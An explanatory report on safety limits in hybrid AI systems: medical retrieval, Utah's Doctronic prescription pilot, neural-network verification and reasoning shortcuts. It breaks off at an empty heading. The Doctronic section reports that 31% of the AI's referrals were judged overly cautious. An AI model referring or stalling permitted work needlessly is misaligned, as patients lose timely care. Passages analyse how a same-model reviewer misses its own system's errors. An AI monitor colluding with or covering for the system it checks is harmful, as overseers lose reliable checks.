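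The benefit of retrieval depends heavily on what the search finds. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined the whole process for GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 200 questions. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the models often failed to pick out the useful ones. Retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of the answers by up to 6% compared with using the same models without it. Newer models are probably better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they still cannot use a guideline that the search did not find.

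Preparing guidelines for a model can improve its accuracy more than simply supplying them. *Optimization of Hepatological Clinical Guidelines Interpretation by Large Language Models* (Kresevic et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 20 questions about treating hepatitis C. The model alone was right 43% of the time. It was right 99% of the time when given guidelines that the researchers had reorganised into a consistent structure, with tables converted to text. The questions came from the same guidelines, so the test measured whether the model could apply a document it was given, not whether it could treat a patient.

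In all these systems the medical knowledge is a soft constraint, because the model can ignore it. In RxEval, for example, models sometimes chose a drug from the allergy list in their prompts, an error that a simple program would have caught every time. Retrieval is therefore better for open questions, such as which treatment a guideline recommends, and a database check is better for closed ones, such as whether a drug is on a list.

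These comparisons measure answers to written questions. They are reasonable evidence that good sources make a model more accurate, but weak evidence about harm to patients.

### An AI that may not give advice

Developers can also limit what the AI may do. *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrailed version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that takes a patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician edits or approves these before the patient receives any advice.

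Google used actors playing patients in 60 scenarios to test an AI that interviews patients but is not allowed to advise them. A group of primary-care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same restriction. Independent raters preferred the AI's interviews, summaries and proposed plans, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. However, the clinicians were not used to interviewing patients without advising them, so the comparison favoured the AI. The study also did not test the same AI without the restriction, so it does not show how much the restriction contributed to safety.

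The ban on advice relies on a second language-model component, which checks each draft reply and rewrites it if it contains individual advice. Code could hardly do this, because the difference between information and advice lies in the meaning rather than in any particular word. "Chest pain can come from the heart" is general information, while "yours sounds like heartburn" is advice. But a learned checker can misjudge a reply for the same reasons as the model it checks. Code could easily enforce the other limit by refusing to send the plan until a physician has approved it. The value of that approval depends on how closely the physician reads, and a physician who has approved 50 good plans in a row may read the next one less carefully, much as doctors can stop paying attention to drug alerts after seeing many of them.

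### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026 Doctronic, an AI company, has renewed prescriptions for people in Utah under an agreement that suspends some of the state's laws. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or pill bottle.
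2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician.

The AI may renew only 192 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and may not change a treatment. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser plan, in which the company samples only 10% of cases in the second phase.

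Results from the first five months come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This method can raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

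The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. That is much better than the drug-alert example, where fewer than 5% of warnings were right.

Out of 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and about 22 of them would satisfy neither physician. In the first phase, physicians review every renewal in advance and can stop all 22. In the last phase, they review only 5% to 10% of renewals afterwards, so they would see one or two of the 22, and the patients may already have the drugs. The results of the first phase therefore do not show how safe the last phase will be.

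Later figures are less complete. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing records obtained by local journalists, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if all 600 patients had been unharmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200 by the rule of three. The effects of a missed blood test might also take months to appear.

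### Objections to the Utah pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after its launch, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing each decision, and pointed out that the state can change or cancel the pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

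The most serious technical objection, made by researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and quoted by Nonalgorithmic, is that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts records which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests or diagnoses.

Utah considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends encouraging patients to share it instead of requiring it. A requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate, and missing medicines also causes harm. The memorandum adds that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills using dispensing records alone.

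Those are fair points, but the memorandum also argues that records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes requiring blood tests for four other drugs on the list: chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure, and apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had passed both the company's review and the state's, which shows that the safety of a restricted list depends on the judgement of the people who choose the drugs.

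In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was adding outside evaluators and more medical pilots. The evaluators' findings will be more informative than agreement rates from the company's own staff, especially if they follow patients after the renewal.

### Who or what enforces each limit

The limits in these systems differ greatly in strength, even where developers describe all of them as safeguards.

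| Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| Ordinary drug alert | Code raises it, but a clinician can dismiss it |
| Cap on insulin | Code, on every dose |
| Guidelines in a prompt | Nothing; the model may ignore them |
| AMIE gives no individual advice | Another learned model |
| AMIE's plan needs approval | A physician |
| Doctronic renews only listed drugs | Probably code; the state reports "hard stops" for controlled substances |
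| Doctronic refers difficult cases | Its AI, by criteria the company has not published in detail |
| Doctronic's conversations stay within guidelines | Another language model, which reviews them |
| Doctronic's renewals are appropriate | A physician in advance at first, later only in samples |

Doctronic's strictest limits are on which drugs it may renew. Judging whether a listed drug still suits a particular patient is harder, and for this the system relies mostly on learned models and what the patient tells it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office judged that the system's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

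### Old rules, several illnesses and missing facts

Medical rules go out of date. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, encouraged many men aged up to 79 to take aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In 2022 it advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking it for that purpose. A checker that still had the 2009 rule would enforce it as reliably as it would the 2022 one. MYCIN's developers kept its rules current, which helped in one test case involving a treatment that had appeared only in recent journals. A hospital needs people to update the rules for as long as it uses the system.

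Guidelines also disagree. American heart specialists have recommended treating many patients to a blood pressure below 130, while American family doctors have favoured 140. If a patient's pressure is 135, a program that enforces one target will flag an order that follows the other. Someone has to choose which target the program enforces, and users may think the choice is settled because the program applies it consistently.

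Guidelines are harder to apply to patients with several illnesses, because most cover one disease at a time. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions. She would have had to take 12 drugs on a complicated daily schedule, and some of the recommendations could have interfered with others.

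Checking drugs in pairs is not always enough. *Concurrent Use of Diuretics, Angiotensin Converting Enzyme Inhibitors, and Angiotensin Receptor Blockers with Non-steroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs and Risk of Acute Kidney Injury* (Lapi and colleagues, 2013) examined people taking drugs for high blood pressure. Adding a painkiller such as ibuprofen to one of these drugs did not measurably raise the rate of sudden kidney damage, but adding it to both a diuretic and a drug such as lisinopril was associated with a 31% higher rate. Utah's list includes all three kinds of drug. Its 192 entries form 18,336 pairs but more than 1.1 million groups of three, and nobody has studied most of those groups. A learned model trained on a broad range of text might flag a dangerous group that no rule covers, which is a good reason to let it add warnings but not to let it cancel the fixed ones.

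A correct rule can fail unnoticed when facts are missing. If a patient's record lists no penicillin allergy because nobody asked, allergy-checking software finds no conflict and approves amoxicillin. Software can avoid this by storing "no allergy, confirmed" and "not known" as different answers, and approving the drug only when the record says "no allergy, confirmed". MYCIN accepted "unknown" as an answer. In one test case, it would have treated a dangerous form of meningitis even if the doctor had overlooked the patient's telltale rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid were enough to justify treatment.

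However, if the allergy field is blank for 20% of patients, the stricter rule sends one order in five to a person, and most of those patients turn out to have no allergy. Asking the patient first, as Doctronic's chatbot tries to do, would resolve many of these cases, but some patients forget a reaction or were too young to remember it.

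## What can be proved about the parts of a hybrid system?

Some of the strictest safeguards in cars and hospitals are limits that ordinary code enforces on every output, such as a cap on insulin. Engineers can test that code on many inputs, or they can try to prove that it works on all of them. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps, which a computer can check, that ends in a statement of the form

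for every x in X, the output f(x) has property P

where f is the program or network, X is a stated set of inputs and P is a stated property.

Suppose a dosing program gives a wrong answer for one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding that input. An attempt to prove the program correct cannot succeed, and a good verification tool will often return the failing input, called a counterexample. But a proof covers only the stated inputs, the stated property and a mathematical description of the program. A test on a real pump also exercises the sensor, the battery and the processor, so engineers need both proofs and tests.

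### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Many networks are built from units like h₁ and h₂, called rectified linear units or ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose y sets the speed of a pump, and the specification is that y must never be negative. At the four corners of the input square, y is 0, 0, 1 and 2, so it meets the specification there, but this doesn't prove that it does at the infinitely many other points in the square.

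The simplest proof method computes the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the lower bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. Those two values can't occur together, since h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h₂ is 0 too.

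A better method keeps track of the inputs by replacing each bent function with a straight line. Over this range, h₂ is never above (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

That halves the gap but still allows negative values. To close it, split the problem at the point where h₂ switches on:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
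- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative.

One split was enough because h₁ never switches off in this range. A network with n units that could each be on or off may have 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using straight-line bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. For a small enough set of inputs, most units stay on or stay off throughout and don't need splitting. The problem is still NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

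### From aircraft advice to image recognition

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, was an early success in proving properties of neural networks for a realistic safety problem. It studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. One property to be proved was, roughly, that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

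The method extends a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input implies, corrects these mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. This let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Some checks took days, and some never finished.

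Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question has a network, a property and a time limit, which is now under two minutes for the ACAS Xu questions. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, much like the hand calculation, but runs on a graphics processor.

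The networks in the competition vary enormously in size.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 6 | The controller brings the drone back towards a steady state |
| Sort questions to a medical chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a question stay in the same class |
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Certain encounters never lead to certain advice |
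| Recognise objects with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | The label survives small changes to the pixels |
| Recognise objects with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The 94% does not mean that engineers could verify 94% of the networks in use. The teams that enter the competition vote on which sets of questions go into the main track, and only 18 of those questions concern VGGNet16. The vision transformers, which their designers shrank to two or three layers to make verification possible, label only about 60% of images correctly.

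The models used in hospitals and cars are often much larger than VGGNet16. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models tested on the altered medical exam, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many. A two-megapixel colour image contains 6 million numbers, 40 times as many as VGGNet16 takes as input. A driving network receives images from several cameras many times a second.

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it usually becomes less accurate. One set of networks in the competition recognises ten kinds of object in small images. The standard version trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label under any such change. When the designers trained for changes of 8/255, the proved share fell to 35.5% and accuracy fell to 57.2%, which is too low for a detector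 in a car.

Verifiers also produce errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers, although Anthropic's Claude wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

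### Why "this is a pedestrian" is hard to specify

Even an unlimited verifier would need a property to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can define the inputs that count as "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities on angles and speeds. For a pedestrian detector, the set would contain every image that shows a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a set as a formula, and the formula would itself be a perfect detector. The set would have to include a woman pushing a bicycle, a person in a wheelchair on a wet night and a child whose head is just visible above a bonnet, but exclude a life-size poster of a footballer. People would also disagree about some images, such as one of a cyclist with one foot on the ground.

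Most researchers therefore prove robustness instead. They take an image that people have labelled and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image close to it:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i, the label of x′ equals the label of x

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. Robustness to changes this small is useful against faint noise and some deliberate attacks. But a network that robustly recognises a pedestrian in one photograph may still miss the same person after they take a step, because the movement changes many pixels by far more than ε.

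Another approach describes the images with a second network. In one competition task, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance from the camera. A detector then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every setting within a small range. This property is closer to what a driver cares about than a limit on pixel changes, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to an overturned lorry if the generator never draws one.

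Verification of the medical questions in the competition leaves a similar gap. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier examines only the small network, on a box of values that encloses the known rewordings of a question. A patient's wording may fall outside the box, and nobody has proved anything about how the language model would convert it.

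### Proofs about rules and controllers

Explicit rules are easier to verify because their inputs already have stated meanings. An allergy checker receives the name of a drug and a list of allergies rather than a grid of pixels. For larger sets of rules, engineers can use a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to search for a situation in which two rules require incompatible actions. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists, usually without checking every combination of facts.

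Suppose a car has the rules "stay still for a school bus with flashing lights" and "move if you are obstructing a priority vehicle". A solver would quickly find that these rules conflict when the car judges that it is obstructing a school bus with flashing lights. If Waymo's engineers had written these instructions as formal rules, a solver could have revealed the conflict before the software update that made its cars drive past school buses. The engineers would still have had to decide which rule took priority.

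Controllers and monitors need a different kind of proof, because a machine's speed and position change continuously. Engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false. For a car approaching a wall, let

s = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the deceleration under full braking. The last term is the braking distance, so s is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. During full braking, d falls at a rate of v and v falls at a rate of a, so the rate of change of s is

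−v + (2v × a)/(2a) = 0

Braking therefore leaves s unchanged. Suppose a monitor passes on the network's command for the next tenth of a second only if s would still be at least 0 afterwards, even if the car accelerated as hard as it could. Otherwise the monitor brakes. Then s starts at 0 or more and never becomes negative, so the car never hits the wall. This proof covers every speed, distance and command the network might give. The proof of the RSS following distance works in much the same way.

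Real controllers are more complicated, but engineers have verified some with computer-checked proofs. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm for a Surgical Robot* (2013), by Yanni Kouskoulas, David Renshaw and colleagues, examines a robot that moves an instrument together with the surgeon. The robot pushes back when the instrument nears a region it must not enter. Kouskoulas and colleagues found that the existing algorithm was unsafe in some circumstances and worked out exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a new one, with a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs.

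In that work, attempting a proof exposed a flaw, and the finished proof ruled out others like it. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the robot and its control algorithm, so it does not rule out a loose joint, a wrongly marked boundary or a programming error in the code that runs on the robot.

### What happens when AI writes the proofs

Ruling out programming errors requires verifying the code itself, which used to be extremely expensive. For example, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software.

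Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a much cheaper way to get such proofs. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement that the program exits normally on every input, and Claude wrote the proof.

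EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in 239 test programs. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A fuzz test might try billions of inputs, but no computer could ever try every possible file of that size.

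The proofs total about 180 million lines written for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At CompCert's rate of about 14,000 lines per person-year, writing 180 million lines would have taken nearly 13,000 person-years, although a person would probably have written much shorter proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

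Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from these results, but as with proofs checked by Lean, readers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. They do have to trust Rocq, the model of the processor and the statement being proved. The choice of processor also matters, because most computers do not use RISC-V. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 also used AI models, guided by human experts.

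Writing the proof therefore no longer takes the most effort for many ordinary programs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now the specification and the model of the system. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with those tasks, but their argument is sound. Anthropic could reuse existing tests to state "does not crash" because that property applies to almost any program. "Never gives a child more than the maximum dose" is specific to one program, and a pharmacist has to supply the maximum. A proof that a dosing program never crashes doesn't rule out its giving ten times the right dose.

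Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) argues that errors which break a program's unwritten rules rarely cause the failures automated tools look for. A language model can suggest what those rules might be, but someone who knows the subject has to confirm them.

Making proofs faster and less expensive to write helps the symbolic part of a hybrid much more than the learned part. Hospitals and carmakers could probably now afford to verify the compiled code of an allergy checker or a braking monitor, and to repeat the proof after each update. Programmers write ordinary code as steps with definite purposes, which a proof can follow. A trained network has few such steps, and proving that it recognizes pedestrians would also require a precise definition of a pedestrian, which faster proof-writing does not provide.

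### Verifying the network and the rules together

Since the rules in a hybrid get their inputs from a network, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verified the two parts as a single calculation. In their driving example, one network looks at a dashcam image and estimates the probability of a red light (r) and of a car in front (c). A second network looks at the same image and gives probabilities for braking (b) and accelerating (a), which add up to 1. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the outputs satisfy the rules is

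P = b + a(1 − r)(1 − c)

because the car may always brake, and may accelerate only if the way is clear. With r = 0.6, c = 0.8, b = 0.7 and a = 0.3, P is 0.724. The researchers count an image as robust if P stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to its pixels.

To prove this, the verifier first needs a range for each network output. Suppose that, over all the permitted changes, r stays between 0.5 and 0.7, c between 0.7 and 0.9, b between 0.6 and 0.8, and a between 0.2 and 0.4. Putting the least favourable end of each range into the formula gives

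P ≥ 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606

so the image is robust. The bound is slightly too low, because a cannot be 0.2 when b is 0.6, but it is good enough here.

With complicated rules, finding the exact minimum may require trying all 2ⁿ combinations of high and low values for n outputs. Manginas and colleagues instead passed simple ranges through the networks and the rules together. They compared this quicker method with exact handling of the rules on a task in which a network reads handwritten digits and rules add them up. With five digits, they proved 76.7% of examples robust using the quicker method and 78.3% when they handled the rules exactly. When they allowed larger changes to the images, the exact method failed to verify a single five-digit example in 72 hours.

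They then applied the quick method to 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R driving videos, training the networks on 80% of the frames and verifying them on the rest. Each image was 240 by 320 pixels, and each network had six layers. The table shows how many test images they could prove robust.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
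| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The verifier took less than a tenth of a second per image, so speed was not the problem. The changes to the images were also very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the method could prove nothing even for changes a quarter of that size. The networks may still withstand such changes despite the 0%, because simple ranges can be far too loose, as they were for the hand-worked network. Manginas and colleagues suggest trying tighter bounds and networks trained for verification, which would both help.

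A more basic weakness of the property is that its formula compares the two networks' outputs only with each other, not with what is actually on the road. If both networks fail to detect a red light, so that r = 0, c = 0 and a = 1, then P = 1, the best possible score, even though the car drives through the light. A proof of robustness would then show only that the networks' outputs still agree when the image changes slightly.

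Nobody seems to have verified a much larger neurosymbolic driving system since then, but the tools for stating the problem have improved. In 2026 the verification community adopted a new version of its standard language, which can describe properties that involve several networks at once. Ladner and colleagues report that most of the competing tools could handle most of the questions written in it.

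Engineers can also prove a conditional statement about the whole system without verifying the network. In the example of the car and the wall, suppose the sensors never overestimate the distance by more than e metres. If the monitor subtracts e from every reading, the earlier proof still holds, and the car stops in time whenever that assumption is true. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the sensors correctly read 25 metres, an e of 5 metres lowers the highest speed the monitor allows from 20 m/s to about 18 m/s.

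The chance of hitting the wall is then no greater than the chance that the sensors overestimate the distance by more than 5 metres, if the brakes and software work as the model assumes. Engineers can measure the chance of such an error by comparing the car's readings with surveyed distances, without defining what a wall looks like. They must count a wall that the sensors fail to detect as an error larger than any allowance.

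## What evidence is needed that the whole system is safe in the world?

The proof that a car will stop before a wall holds only while the sensors stay within their error allowance and the brakes work as the model assumes. Every proved rule has this limitation, because it acts on what perception reports, in a world that may differ from the model. Engineers can therefore bound the chance of harm by adding three chances:

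P(harm) ≤ P(perception breaks its contract) + P(the world breaks the model's assumptions) + P(the rule fails although both hold)

The perception system's contract is a stated limit on its errors, such as "never overestimates a distance by more than 5 metres". A crash into the wall requires at least one of the three failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Proving that a safety rule is coded correctly does not rule out errors in the information it receives. Suppose a hospital has proved that its allergy checker compares drugs with allergies correctly. A language model supplies the allergies by reading each patient's record, and it misses 1 in 1,000 recorded allergies. Another 20 in 1,000 allergic patients have no allergy on record. If doctors order penicillin for 1,000 patients who are allergic to it, about 21 could receive it despite the proof. The hospital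 would gain more from asking patients about their allergies than from improving the checker's code.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested this dependence by corrupting the concepts that a hybrid passed to its rules. The rules stayed the same, but the final answers became less accurate as the concepts got worse.

The bound also covers only the harms that the specification describes. For example, a checker that blocks every forbidden penicillin prescription can still allow another drug at ten times the right dose.

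### Failures that hit two channels at once

Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁷ critical failures per hour leaves little room for perception errors. Suppose a proof has removed the last term, and engineers allow 4 × 10⁻⁸ for unexpected conditions such as undetected ice. Perception errors can then account for at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a camera and its software miss a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), their failure rate is more than a thousand times too high for them to be used alone.

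The engineers add a radar with the same failure rate, and the car brakes if either channel reports an object. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

which is well within the budget. But suppose 1% of the failures have a cause that hits both channels at once, such as wet snow covering the front of the car. The joint rate is then about

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

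which is ten times the target for the whole car.

A third sensor would not help if the snow covers it too. If 1% of failures still hit both channels, making each channel ten times more reliable would lower the joint failure rate only to 10⁻⁷ per hour, still above the budget. To meet the budget with the original sensors, the engineers would have to cut the share of failures that hit both channels to about 0.05%. To show this by counting, they would need to observe about 6,000 camera failures with no shared ones among them, by the rule of three, which would take about 60 million hours of driving. It is more practical to create snow, glare and dirt on purpose and measure how well each channel performs.

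A checker has the same problem if it shares something with the system it checks.

| What they share | Error that could hit both | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the only camera | Block one sensor at a time on a test track |
| Training data | Neither has seen an overturned lorry | Use scenes held back from both |
| Model | Both overlook an allergy far up a long record | Count how many of the system's own errors the checker catches |
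| Source records | The record wrongly lists no allergies | Ask the patient |

Suppose a prescribing model makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 orders, and a second copy of the same model reviews each order. In a test with errors that pharmacists invented, the reviewer catches 95%. At that rate, one error would get through in every 20,000 orders. But a copy is especially likely to repeat the first model's errors. If it catches only 40% of those, six errors get through in every 10,000 orders, 12 times the rate. Developers should therefore test a reviewer mainly on errors that the system has actually made.

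A human reviewer can also make the same errors as the system. If a physician reads only the model's summary of a patient's history, and the summary omits a reaction to a drug, the physician will probably approve an order for that drug.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Perception can also have errors that testing the final decisions does not reveal. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on "reasoning shortcuts", in which a hybrid system reaches correct decisions that satisfy its rules even though its internal concepts are wrong.

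For example, a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its engineers train the network only on whether a human driver stopped. The network could learn to swap the two concepts:

| On the road | Network reports | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops |
| Both | Both | Stops |

The car always does the right thing, so training never corrects the swap. The swap becomes dangerous only when someone reuses the concepts, as in Marra and colleagues' ambulance example.

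When the road is clear, the network must report nothing. In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will still stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to describe the four situations, and the 26 wrong ones are shortcuts. More data will not rule them out, even if it contains no errors and covers every situation.

A network may also satisfy a rule trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A network trained to obey "if there is a pedestrian, brake" could therefore learn to satisfy the rule by never reporting a pedestrian. The risk is greatest when labelled examples are few and the rules provide most of the training signal.

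Shortcuts also undermine some of the main reasons for choosing a hybrid. If a car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, the system will list a red light as the reason. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but this would actually show that it stops for red lights.

### How common are shortcuts?

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes an experiment in which hybrids learned to tell whether the number of 1s among three binary digits was odd or even. The training data included every combination of digits. The researchers tried three ways of building in the rule, and for each they trained networks until they had 30 that were nearly perfect. All 90 had learned a shortcut. When the researchers changed the design so that the network handled each digit separately, no network learned a shortcut.

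The researchers also tested a hybrid on real dashcam images, with 21 concepts such as "red light" and four actions such as "stop". The hybrid's design guaranteed that every answer obeyed the rules. It scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Training it on labelled concepts as well raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept scores, since some labels were poor and some objects are hard to recognise. But the 21-point rise shows that the network could learn much better concepts than it did when trained on actions alone.

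*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained systems on computer-generated traffic scenes under ordinary rules, then tested them under rules that let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
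| Hybrid using probabilities (DeepProbLog) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hybrid using degrees of truth (logic tensor networks) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Both hybrids lost less performance than the plain network, which had no written rules to update. But the network built on CLIP had no written rules either, and it lost the least. The scenes were artificial and the plain network's results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking means little. The test still gives reason to doubt that a hybrid will adapt well to a new rule just because someone can write the rule down.

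### Remedies for shortcuts

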